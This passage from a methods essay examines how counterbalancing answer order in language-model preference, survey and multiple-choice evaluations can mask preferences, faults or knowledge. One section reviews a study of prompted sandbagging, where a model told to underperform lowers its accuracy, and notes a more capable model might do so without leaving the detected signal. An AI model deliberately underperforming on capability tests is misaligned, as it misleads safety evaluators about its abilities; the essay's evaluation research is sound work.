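But this defence doesn't show that the model is indifferent. In the example it clearly prefers x, and the position effect hides most of that preference. Treating order as variance is closer to the view that order effects are noise, and it doesn't assume that a fixed letter means anything. The participant also cited a chart in which variance falls as models become more capable. That chart shows how much utilities differ between models, so it is not evidence about how much order affects any one model.

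### What follows if order effects mean indifference

If Mazeika and colleagues are right, order counterbalancing puts the model's answers in a different form without losing any evidence about its preferences. On this view, always picking the first option, always picking the second and answering at random are different ways of expressing indifference. The difference between the two orders would then show only which of these habits the model uses when it is indifferent, so a tester interested in preferences could safely discard that difference.

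Much of *Utility Engineering* depends on identifying indifference correctly. Its best-known results are exchange rates, the amounts of two goods that a model values equally. The paper calculates, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although such figures also depend on how the question is worded. To study patience, the researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum later, and estimated the later sum at which a model would be indifferent. If the order of the options had overridden a real preference in these comparisons, averaging the answers could make a model look indifferent when it wasn't, and the estimates could be wrong.

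Later studies have adopted the method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* uses it to measure models' preferences about educational theory. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits Thurstonian utilities for 28 combinations of model and subject area, and every fit exceeded 85% accuracy on held-out pairs. This accuracy shows that the utilities predict most of a model's choices, but a fit can reach it even if the model had real preferences on some of the pairs it answered by letter.

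## The view that a corrected score can itself be an artifact

Readers usually take a neutral result as a finding rather than as a sign that the test has failed. They read an even split in a survey as balanced opinion, an even split between two outcomes as indifference, and 25% on a four-option test as a lack of knowledge of the subject. But a model that ignores the content gets exactly these values under order counterbalancing. Won and colleagues object that the correction then hides a fault and replaces it with something that looks like a finding.

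In an early example, Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked 26 small models whether each of 885 statements was true. The statements included facts, conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and the options were "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer", in that order. Thirteen models answered "A" nearly every time, which was plainly a fault because "Yes" was correct for only about 5% of the statements. When the researchers shuffled the options, 11 of the 13 spread their answers over all four. A reader who saw only the shuffled results could conclude that these models were cautious, because they seemed unsure about many statements and unwilling to discuss many others. Khatun and Brown avoided that mistake because they had run both versions.

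### Census questions for 43 models

The most detailed case comes from survey research. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 language models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They compared the models' answers with the anonymised answers of about 3.2 million people from 2019. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the results describe earlier generations.

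A language model has no sex, income or health insurance, so none of its answers could be correct. As in earlier studies of models' opinions, the researchers wanted to find out whose answers the model's resembled. They took the probabilities that each model assigned to the letters A, B and so on as the next piece of text, rescaled them to add up to one, and treated them as shares of a population. For example, a rescaled probability of 70% for A represented 70% of people choosing that option.

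They measured how evenly the answers were spread with normalised entropy:

H = −(Σ p log p) / log k

Here p is the share of each option and k is the number of options. An even spread scores 1, a 90–10 split between two options scores 0.47, and a distribution with everything on one option scores 0. Among people, entropy varies widely from question to question. For example, the population divides almost evenly by sex, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The models' entropy hardly varied with the question, but it differed between models and tended to rise with model size.

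The researchers suspected that the letters were responsible, and defined a measure called A-bias:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over the orders of the options. Every option appears under A equally often, so the A-bias is zero if letters have no influence. A model that always answers "A" has an A-bias of 0.5 on a question with two options and 0.75 on one with four. Every model showed a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer, which often put nearly all their probability on one letter. The bias persisted when the researchers moved the label A away from the first position, so the letter itself had some influence.

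They then corrected for it by averaging each model's answers over all orders of the options, or over a large sample of orders where there were too many to run. For base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, the corrected entropy was close to 1 on every question and at every size. The smallest models got this score because they had mostly answered "A", and averaging spread those answers over all the options. Larger models got it because their probabilities were already more evenly spread. The corrected scores therefore showed no difference between the smallest and larger models, or between the question about sex and the one about childbirth.

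Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, gave answers that varied more from question to question, but this did not consistently bring them closer to people's answers. GPT-4 came closest, but its corrected answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

### Aligned with whoever answers most evenly

Near-uniform answers become misleading when a researcher asks which group a model represents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared a model's answer distribution m with a group's answer distribution g using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ m log(m/g). It is zero when the two match and grows quickly when the model favours an answer few people in the group give.

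Suppose a model splits 50–50 on every two-option question, while one group splits 60–40 and another splits 90–10. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.02 from the first group and 0.51 from the second, so the model seems far better aligned with the first. But it would be just as close to a group that leaned the opposite way, 40–60. The ranking depends only on how evenly each group answers, and any model that ignored the questions and answered evenly would produce the same ranking.

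Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and again in opinion surveys covering thousands of questions. It offers another explanation for a well-known 2023 result. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models best matched people who were moderate, had low incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic, and poorly matched widowed people and those over 65. In those surveys, the well-matched groups had the answers spread most evenly across the options, compared with other groups of the same kind (ideology, income or religion). Widowed people and those over 65 had the least evenly spread answers among the marital status and age groups. The differences in match may therefore reflect how evenly each group's answers were spread, rather than any particular similarity between the models' views and the group's.

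This pattern was already present in the census results before any averaging, so the correction did not create it. The divergence measure may explain the pattern. A model that always answers "A" will sometimes pick an option that almost nobody in a group chose, which raises its divergence most for groups with lopsided answers. In the example above, if each group's more popular option comes first half the time, the model's average divergence is 0.71 from the 60–40 group and 1.20 from the 90–10 group, so the 60–40 group still seems better represented.

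Under the original order, some models appeared much closer to people than others, but averaging removed most of these differences. The defenders of averaging are right on this point, since the differences had come from the letters. But a researcher who received only the corrected answers would have missed the clearest sign that many of the models were not responding to the questions.

Before the correction, three instruction-tuned models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct) did not follow the pattern on one set of opinion surveys. Their initial training had used more computation than that of any other model in the study, so the result may not hold for today's much stronger systems.

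### Reversed scales in newer surveys

Researchers still treat answer order as a problem when they survey models. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for human respondents, lists as a known difficulty that corrected answers move towards a uniform distribution. It adds that an instruction-tuned model's letter probabilities often don't match the answer it writes out, which limits what the census method can show about such models. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects in every model tested on 134 four-option opinion questions. In the same study, reversing which end of an agreement scale meant "agree" generally made no significant difference to how closely the models' answers matched people's.

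Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a large effect from reversing scales. They had a small model, Phi-3-mini, answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of one of ten groups, such as liberals, Germans or older people. They assigned the group either by describing it in the prompt or by using OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts from one group. They collected 500 answers per question, with the answer options reversed in half of them, and converted all answers to a common scale from 0 to 1.

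Average answers were about 0.20 higher in the original order for every group. A prompt to answer as a liberal produced an average of 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in reverse, and a prompt to answer as a conservative produced 0.44 and 0.27. Reversing the options lowered the "liberal" average by 0.22. The two political groups differed by only 0.04 in the original order and by 0.01 in reverse, where the conservative average was higher. These averages pool questions on many subjects, so they understate how much the groups may differ on any one of them. Even so, a tester who used a single order could easily mistake an order effect for an opinion.

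For their main results, Williams and colleagues used both orders equally. This balances the lean in the average but increases the variance. When two equally large sets of answers have means that differ by d, mixing them adds d²/4 to the variance. A difference of 0.20 adds 0.01, and the true addition is probably larger because the effect varies between questions. The variance under persona prompts was about 0.075 on average, so order accounts for at least about 13% of it. The paper uses this variance to measure how diverse a group's opinions are. Part of the apparent disagreement among simulated Germans or liberals therefore comes from the model answering the same question differently in the two orders. OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than those of real respondents, and the mixing must have contributed to that too.

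The same study included a test that is harder to pass by accident. People's answers to different questions are correlated, so groups that value one thing highly also tend to value certain others. Williams and colleagues compared these correlations in the models and in the human data. The patterns in two random halves of the human sample agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999. OpinionGPT matched the human pattern at only 0.09 and the persona prompts at 0.16, although OpinionGPT had come closer to people's answers on single questions. A corrected average can therefore match a population on individual questions while barely reproducing how that population's answers are related.

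### The same accuracy from different behaviour

Even when questions have correct answers, and a model can't score well without using the content, an average score at chance doesn't show whether the model favours particular answer slots. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of whether models can answer legal questions from the options alone, explains why. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy when the correct answer is in a given slot is the rate at which it picks that slot. These rates add up to 100%, so their average over four slots is 25% whichever slot the model favours. One model, Nova Pro, clearly favoured some slots over others, but its average over the four was 27.1%, which the study could not distinguish from chance.

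Above the neutral point, the corrected accuracy mixes what a model knows with what it does when it doesn't use the content:

| Behaviour | Accuracy when A is correct | Accuracy when B, C or D is correct | Order-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Guesses every answer | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Knows half the answers, picks A on the rest | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Knows half the answers, guesses the rest | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
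| Knows every answer, but picks A on half the questions | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |

The score of 62.5% is half of 100% plus half of 25%. The usual correction for guessing subtracts 25 points and divides by 0.75, which gives 50%. This is the right estimate of knowledge for the third and fourth models. It is badly wrong for the fifth, which knows every answer but has its knowledge overridden by position half the time. Accuracy by slot shows that position matters, but it can't distinguish the third model from the fifth. To tell them apart, the tester would have to ask the questions another way, for instance without options.

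Real models with nearly equal corrected scores can also differ greatly in how they reach them. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) fine-tuned several improved versions of Laya, a small decision model, which scores the options it receives instead of writing an answer. They tested these versions on 951 questions with the options in several orders. Three of the versions had average accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.0%. The most accurate of the three, which was trained with the options in a fixed order, was also the most sensitive to order. Its answer changed with the order on 11.4% of questions, compared with 7.2% for a version trained with shuffled options and 0.5% for one that reads the options in parallel.

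Position bias is also easy to overlook before any correction. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system whose accuracy of 84% did not seem unusual to its developers. When they counted the letters it had chosen, D, the last option, accounted for 22 of 50 answers. They then asked each question with its options in three different orders and took a majority vote. On a separate set of questions, this changed two answers, both from wrong to right. But anyone who counted only the options that won the vote would have been less likely to notice the bias.

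Combining orders can even make an unreliable answer look like a consistent mistake. Ok and colleagues tested a method that asks each question in one order and in its reverse, multiplies the two probabilities for each option, and selects the option with the largest product. On tests with at least three options, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points on average, but the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer under every rotation also rose, by 6.2 points. Before the correction, many of these answers had changed with the order, which would have warned a tester not to rely on them. In nine cases out of ten, the corrected answer was the wrong option the model had already chosen most often, so these answers were not arbitrary, but the method hid how much they had varied with the order.

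### Underperforming on purpose

The ambiguity of low scores matters most when someone has a reason to want a low score. Governments and developers test models for dangerous abilities, and a model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly, may look safer than it is. A corrected score near the neutral point would suggest that the ability is missing.

In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on 2,000 questions with ten options each. Only Llama-3-8B clearly did so, and its accuracy dropped from 38.0% to 21.7%. When it answered normally, it spread its choices almost evenly over the ten slots. Under the instruction, about half of its choices fell on a single slot, even after the researcher rotated the options. The model was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was in that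 slot, and 4% of the time when it was in the first slot. Averaged over all slots, its accuracy looks like that of a weaker model, but the shift toward one slot shows that something other than a lack of knowledge changed its answers.

The evidence for this signal is limited. It comes from one model under an explicit instruction, and the test that Cacioli specified in advance for individual questions gave an ambiguous result. Only 37% of answers kept the same letter after the rotation, below the 50% threshold, although the overall distribution barely changed. A more capable model could recognise the correct answer and choose among the others without favouring any position, which would not produce this signal.

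A concentration of answers in one slot does not prove that a model is sandbagging, either. The small models that always answered "A" in 2024 were not sandbagging, and storing a model's weights at 3 bits, as in the experiment described earlier, can also push most of its answers into one slot. The pattern is informative mainly when a tester can compare it with the same model's normal behaviour. A tester who has kept only the order-averaged accuracy cannot make that comparison.

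### Scores too high to show a bias

A corrected score can also mislead when accuracy is high, because a model that gets almost everything right can show little position bias. Ok and colleagues give the exact limit. If a model answers N questions in K rotations with an average accuracy of a, it gives NK(1 − a) wrong answers. Only one option is correct, so every question on which the model's choice changes between rotations includes at least one wrong answer, and the share of questions that flip can't exceed K(1 − a). With four options, up to 100% of questions can flip at an accuracy of 75%, but at most 20% can at 95% and at most 8% at 98%.

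In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) gave four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, questions from five MMLU subjects with the answer options in every possible order, for a total of 24,000 requests. His statistical test detected position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The strongest models all score above this range on standard MMLU, so he concludes that a result of "no position bias" on that test means the bias was not measurable.

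This changes how one should read the small gaps reported for recent models. GPT-5.2's accuracy on English MMLU questions varied by only 3.6 percentage points depending on which slot held the correct answer. That stability may partly reflect how easy the questions have become. But Li and colleagues found a gap of 8.1 points for the same model when the prompt contained five worked examples with reasoning. For DeepSeek-V3.2, adding five examples without reasoning widened the gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points. A tester who measures position bias with one prompt can't assume that the result holds for another.

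### Current models on harder questions

Harder tests leave more room for a bias to appear. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, used 1,700 graduate-level and legal exam questions on which six recent language models scored between about 56% and 72%. They asked every question in eight orders and, as a control, eight times in the original order. Few earlier studies of order effects had used this control on this scale.

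Average accuracy for each of the six models varied by less than three percentage points across the eight orders of the answer options, but individual answers were less stable. When the researchers reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers, gained 62, and switched from one wrong option to another on 52 questions, so 170 changes produced a net gain of six. Across all eight orders, it gave at least one wrong answer to 11% of the questions it had answered correctly at first.

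The control shows that order caused only a small part of this. GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer on 18% of the questions when the order stayed the same. Across the six models, the share of questions with changed answers was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with reordering than with repetition. For these models, on this kind of question, most of what averaging removes is random variation, as its defenders maintain. A researcher who reordered the options without also repeating the original order would have attributed nearly all of that variation to position.

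Song and colleagues found the opposite in decision models when they tested two versions of Jev, a proprietary model that returns a probability for each option it receives. The share of answers that changed was about 26 percentage points higher when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated, while accuracy again stayed within two points. Jev answered only about half the questions correctly, so these results also suggest that the lower limit in Tamba's study comes from his statistical test, and that tracking individual answers can reveal order effects in weaker models too.

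The contrast was sharpest among twelve models that other developers had built to imitate Jev. One of them, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, gave the same answer to each of the 1,700 questions in all eight repetitions. When the order of the options changed, it got 23% of its originally correct answers wrong at least once, the best result of the twelve. A developer who tested such a model would find steady accuracy and repeatable answers, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that its choices depend only on what the options say.

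## Does answering by position mean having no preference?

The main alternative to the indifference view is that the model prefers one option but also gives a bonus to whichever option is in a certain position. When the bonus is larger than the preference, the model chooses by position. Answering "A" in both orders would then show that the preference is smaller than the bonus, but not that it is absent.

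The improvement in prediction that Appendix G of *Utility Engineering* offers as evidence for indifference is equally consistent with this rival explanation. If a model adds the same bonus to the first option in every comparison, asking in only one order makes every first option look too good. Averaging the results from both orders cancels this error and leaves the preferred option ahead, so the predictions improve whether or not the model was indifferent.

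The choice between money and a car doesn't settle the question either. Suppose GPT-4o values the car at $5,000 and gives option A a bonus worth $3,000. It would then give the same answers that were recorded, including "A" in both orders at $3,000, even though it values the car $2,000 more than the money. Averaging would hide this preference by valuing the car at about $3,000.

Asking about more sums would test the indifference view. A model that answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and again at $5,000 could not be exactly indifferent both times, because it would then also be indifferent between $2,500 and $5,000. Defenders of the view could reply that the model ignores differences below a certain size, as people often do. But then a corrected score of 0.5 would not mean that the model values the two outcomes equally.

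### What averaging costs if position overrides a preference

The cost is easiest to calculate with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing x divided by the chance of choosing y. This is also called the logit scale. Let u be the model's preference for x, and let b be the bonus for the first position. The log-odds are u + b when x comes first and u − b when it comes second, so

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(u + b)) and p2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − b))

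With u = 1 and b = 3, the model chooses x 98.2% of the time when x is first and 11.9% of the time when it is second. The corrected score is 0.551. Without the bonus, the model would choose x 73.1% of the time, so the corrected score makes a clear preference look like near-indifference. The table shows the same calculation for other preferences with the same bonus.

| Preference u | p1 | p2 | Corrected score | Score without the bonus |
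|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.551 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.631 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.749 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.993 |

With averaging, the corrected score is above 0.5 whenever the model prefers x and exactly 0.5 when it has no preference. A constant bonus therefore changes neither the ranking of the options nor the point at which two goods are equally attractive. But it makes the preference look weaker. Near the neutral point, the corrected score moves only 18% as much as it should, which also makes the point of equality harder to locate from a few answers.

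The corrected scores can rank preferences in the wrong order if the position bonus varies between pairs. A preference of 2 with a bonus of 3 gives a corrected score of 0.631, while a preference of 1 with no bonus gives 0.731, so the weaker preference looks stronger.

A tester who kept both figures could recover both the preference and the position bonus. The log-odds of 0.982 and 0.119 are 4 and −2. Their average is 1, the preference, and half their difference is 3, the bonus. This requires more than a few answers. With ten per order, the model would have an 83% chance of choosing x every time x came first, and the log-odds of ten out of ten are infinite.

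Temperature also affects the corrected score, because sampling divides the log-odds by it. At temperature zero, the model picks the first option whenever its preference is smaller than the bonus, so the corrected score is exactly 0.5 for every preference between −3 and 3.

### Fragile preferences

*Fragile Preferences* uses this effect of temperature to separate tie-breaking from distortion. It classifies the preference between two options by how often a model chooses x over both orders together:

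- The preference is robust if the model chooses x nearly every time at temperature 0 and more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is fragile if the model chooses x about half the time at temperature 0, because position decides, but more than half the time at temperature 1.
- The model is indifferent if it chooses x half the time at both temperatures.

The paper illustrates a fragile preference with a model that values x at 5 and y at 5.1 and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, it always picks the first option. To imitate temperature 1, the researchers add a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value. The model then chooses x 62.5% of the time when x is first and y 87.5% of the time when y is first. Averaged over both orders, it chooses y 62.5% of the time, which reveals its preference for y.

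In this example, averaging the two orders does not distort the result, since y would also win 62.5% of the time without the bonus. When the noise is evenly spread, the bonus raises y's chance of winning in one order exactly as much as it lowers it in the other. These changes are not equal on the S-shaped logit curve, so how much averaging hides depends on the kind of noise, which testers rarely know.

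The researchers tested three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. Each chose between two wall colours for a child's room at four levels of quality, making twelve cases. At temperature 0, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every case, which looked like indifference. At temperature 1, with 50 answers in each order, eight of the twelve cases showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. In the other four cases, the models may have weaker preferences that the test missed, because with 100 answers an ordinary test detects only splits of about 61 to 39 or wider.

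These figures don't show how common fragile preferences are, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs in which neither colour won consistently, and they tested one pair per case. But the selection doesn't weaken the main point, because a tester would otherwise have labelled these pairs indifferent.

A defender of the indifference view could answer that a 60–40 lean is close enough to indifference, and that *Utility Engineering* would have recorded the lean because it sampled at temperature 1. This is a fair reply for that study, although it collected only 20 answers per pair. The reply is weaker for studies that use the same method at temperature 0, such as *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, where any preference smaller than the bonus becomes an exact tie.

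The direction of the bias also counts against the view that a fixed letter stands for "equal". All three models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, though they switched at different points. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favoured the first colour in the two better groups and the second in the two worse ones. The discarded difference therefore contained information about how good the options were that no corrected score for the pair could show. The paper suggests using this difference as a diagnostic signal.

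A comparison of job applicants shows how much a corrected score can understate a preference. GPT-4o-mini chose women over men 54.8% of the time, which seems a slight preference. But it chose the applicant in the favoured position in 92.8% of these comparisons. The two figures imply that women won about 97.6% of the time in the favoured position and 12.0% in the other, while men won only 2.4% of the time in the unfavoured position. These results are close to those in the worked example above. If the logit model holds here, with the variation between applications acting as the noise, GPT-4o-mini would choose women about 70% of the time without the position effect.

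### Position bias grows with uncertainty

A model's answering by position might suggest that it has no preference, if position matters most when the model has little else to go on. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, studied the effect of position by varying the difficulty of 7,609 Italian reading questions. Each question came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In the easiest version, the models also saw the passage containing the answer, and for four of the five models, changing the order of the answers changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Without the passage, the gap grew to 15 points for Gemini 1.5 and 37 for Llama-3.1-8B.

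In the hardest version, both answers were absurd. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first about 65% of the time and the second about 11%, and otherwise gave no valid answer.

A constant bonus predicts the same pattern, as it does for the low-confidence pairs in Appendix G. On the logit scale, a bonus of 1 makes the probability of choosing an option differ by 46 percentage points between the two orders when the model has no preference, but by only 4 points when its preference is 4. Evidence that position bias increases with uncertainty therefore supports the indifference view no more than the rival view.

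The favoured position changed with the subject, which neither a constant bonus nor a fixed letter for "equal" explains. Labruna and colleagues also used 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. One reply in each pair had persuaded the original poster. Gemma-3-12B identified that reply 30% of the time when it came first and 82% when it came second, and the other four models also favoured the second reply. But on pairs of answers that people had rated for quality, Gemma-3-12B identified the preferred answer 74% of the time when it came first and 56% when it came second.

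The researchers suggest that models may have learned from online debates that the stronger argument often comes later. If so, the models were using position as a clue to quality, and choosing by position would reflect a mistaken belief about which reply was better.

### Judges that could answer "equal"

The most direct test is to add "equal" as an option. If a model picks "A" only because it cannot pick "equal", it should stop doing so when "equal" is available. The study of summaries by Zarei and colleagues included this test, with mixed results.

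If the judges flipped under forced choice on pairs they found equally good, the two summaries in those pairs should have been unusually alike. The researchers compared summaries by cosine similarity, which is 1 when a program represents two texts in the same way. It averaged 0.876 for the pairs that flipped and 0.868 for the others, a difference of about a ninth of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence against indifference, because similar content is only a rough guide to equal quality and nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases.

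Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a "low-signal fallback" that a judge uses when it can hardly tell the summaries apart. This resembles the indifference view, but a judge that cannot tell which summary is better has not found them equal. A model could likewise fail to work out which of two outcomes it prefers without valuing them equally. Moving the article also usually changed which position won, because the favoured summary was the one next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

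When the researchers added an "Equal" option, GPT-5-mini behaved partly as the indifference view predicts. With the article first, the share of pairs on which it picked the same position in both orders fell from 27.1% to 12.8%. But on another 26.4% of pairs, it answered "Equal" in one order and chose a summary in the other, so its answers depended on order more often than before. The same happened in six of the eight combinations.

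DeepSeek-V3.1 had flipped on 53.2% of pairs with the article first. When "Equal" was added as an option, the model chose it on one pair out of 1,200, and its flips rose to 69.8%. It was evidently not answering by position because it lacked a way to say "equal", unless training had taught it to avoid ties altogether.

"Equal" worked much better when combined with reflection. The judges assessed consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency separately, and with reflection, they also wrote an analysis of the summaries before choosing. Compared with using neither, the combination reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. For GPT-4o-mini with the summaries first, disagreement was 82.2% with neither, 61.1% with "Equal" alone, 63.2% with reflection alone and 36.4% with both.

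Much of this improvement came from judges answering "Equal" in both orders, which they did on 51% to 67% of comparisons. These answers don't prove that the judges had been indifferent all along, since a judge may use "Equal" to avoid a difficult decision. "Equal" also replaced many choices that had been stable. With reflection and no "Equal" option, the same summary won in both orders on 37% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the setting. With the option, this fell to between 9% and 29%. Some of the stable choices that disappeared were probably luck, since a judge that guesses picks the same summary twice half the time.

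The remaining disagreement was highest where the summaries were most likely to differ, with a median of 42.7% for informativeness and 4.0% for fluency. Two fluent summaries of the same length can report different facts, and weighing those facts is hard. This pattern is more consistent with judges choosing by position when a comparison is hard than with judges doing so when they find no difference. The researchers had no human ratings, so they could not check whether the pairs that the judges called equal really were.

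### Refusals that count as half a vote

Some models answer neither "A" nor "B", and the tester's rule for scoring such replies can also make a model look indifferent. When the program could not read a reply as a choice, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counted it as half a vote for each option. A model that refused every time would score 0.5. A model that chose x 12 times, chose y twice and refused six times would score 0.75, although it chose x in 86% of the replies where it made a choice.

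The rule has a reasonable purpose, because dropping refusals would let a few unrepresentative answers decide the result. But it makes a refusal look like a judgment that the options are equal. It would give Llama-3.1-8B a corrected score of 0.50 on the absurd questions, even though the model mostly chose the first option and gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time. Only a separate count of refusals would show this.

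### Choices that fit no single ranking

Both views assume that a model has one set of preferences, and that an option's position either reveals or distorts them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 jokes, 50 people in a dilemma about a runaway car, 50 city populations and 50 radioactive half-lives. They presented every pair in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels.

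If a model follows one ranking and the noise is the same for every item, its choices obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. When it chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than such noise could explain. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between outcomes, so it can fit some violations of the rule, but it can't produce a cycle like this one.

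The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues examined each wording and each order separately, so mixing wordings or orders did not create the inconsistency. The average excess ranged from almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemma.

Fixing the order does not rule out a position bonus, however. In this analysis, the item with the lower number on the list always came first, or always second. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 2 and 4, and the first position is worth 3. With the lower number first, item 1 beats item 2 by 3 to 2, item 2 beats item 3 by 5 to 4, and item 3 beats item 1 by 4 to 3, so a consistent ranking produces a cycle. The pooled results are stronger evidence on this point because they count both orders equally, so a constant bonus cannot break the rule, though a bonus that varies between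 pairs still could.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. In most cases, a statistical model with several rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as one with a single ranking, although they note that related errors across items could look similar. If they are right, a model might also get a corrected score of 0.5 because it strongly prefers x under one ranking and y under another, and uses each half the time, without any indifference or position bias.

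Zarei and colleagues found hardly any cycles in their own data, at most 1.7% in any setting. But they counted only groups of three summaries in which every pair had the same winner in both orders, and in one setting just 117 of 800 groups qualified. The comparisons in those groups are probably the easy ones, so the result is weak evidence about the pairs on which position matters.

### Preferences that do not motivate

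A model that makes the same choice in both orders may still not have a preference in the ordinary sense. The utilities in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* predicted held-out choices with 94.4% average accuracy. The researchers then told seven models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. In each pair of texts, the prompt for one offered an outcome that the model had ranked high, and the prompt for the other offered one it had ranked low.

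Other models judged the texts without seeing the promises. Excluding ties, the text written under the promise of the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The writing models could do better when asked, since texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time against texts written without one. They also did not ignore outcomes entirely, because they wrote worse when promised a harmful one.

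Although this experiment doesn't test position bias, it shows that utilities can predict a model's answers to forced choices very well and still have no detectable effect on how hard the model works for the outcomes. High held-out accuracy after averaging therefore supports a modest claim about how the model answers such questions, but it can't establish that a letter answer expresses a considered attitude, including indifference.

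### Fitting position as its own term

A tester can estimate the position effect instead of averaging it away. The critic who reran parts of *Utility Engineering* had suggested this, and economists who study choices routinely include a constant for an option's position. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) did this with language models. They showed 240 pairs of hotel rooms to Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and four other features. The researchers then used a logit model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice, with a separate term for being option B.

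For Llama the term was −1.98, and −1.93 when the researchers swapped the rooms, so the effect came from the position and not from the rooms. Gemini's values were further from zero, at −2.42 and −2.89, but Gemini also responded far more strongly to price. Dividing by the effect of price, as the researchers did for the other features, gives a fairer comparison. For Llama, being option A had the same effect as a price cut of about HK$960 in the first run and HK$660 in the second, for rooms that cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. For Gemini, the equivalent price cut was about HK$100 to HK$150. GPT-4o leaned slightly towards option B, but the effect was statistically significant only after the swap.

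This approach keeps separate the two numbers that averaging merges, and if the logit model is right, it avoids weakening the estimated preferences. But Reusens and colleagues could not obtain useful estimates for several smaller models, and Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. If position decides every answer, no statistical method can recover a preference from the answers alone.

A single constant bonus can also be wrong, since the favoured position changed with the quality of the colours in one study and with the type of text in another. Estimating a separate bonus for every pair would avoid this, but that model would fit almost any answers, so it could not be tested. A sensible compromise is to estimate one bonus for each subject and layout, then check it on pairs not used to fit it.

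### What would settle the question

An indifferent model should give the letter A the same probability whichever option it labels. In the worked example, with a preference of 1 and a bonus of 3, the probability of "A" is 98.2% when A labels x and 88.1% when it labels y. The model would usually say "A" in both orders, but the ten-point gap would show that it prefers x. If a provider discloses these probabilities, one request in each order may be enough. Otherwise the tester must estimate them by sampling at temperature 1, and would need about 190 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this preference. With twenty answers, the number used in *Utility Engineering*, the tester would usually miss it.

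Researchers could also use existing data by setting aside every pair that a model answered by letter, fitting utilities to the remaining pairs, and comparing the utilities of the two outcomes in each excluded pair. Under the indifference view, the two utilities should be nearly equal. If position overrides preferences, many should differ, by amounts up to the size of the bonus. The few answers that went against the favoured letter should also mostly have gone to the outcome with the higher utility. This test needs a model with a reasonably consistent ranking, so it would suit some of the models Chawla and colleagues studied better than others.

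A third test is to improve one option slightly. If a model is exactly indifferent between a car and a holiday, adding $500 to the car should make it choose the car in both orders, and adding $500 to the holiday should make it choose the holiday. If it still answers "A" every time, it was not exactly indifferent. Increasing the sum until the answers change would show how strong a preference must be to outweigh the effect of position. Each model would need to be tested separately, because GPT-5-mini dropped more than half of its position-based answers when it could say "Equal", while DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped none.

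## Does an average over seeds describe any one model?

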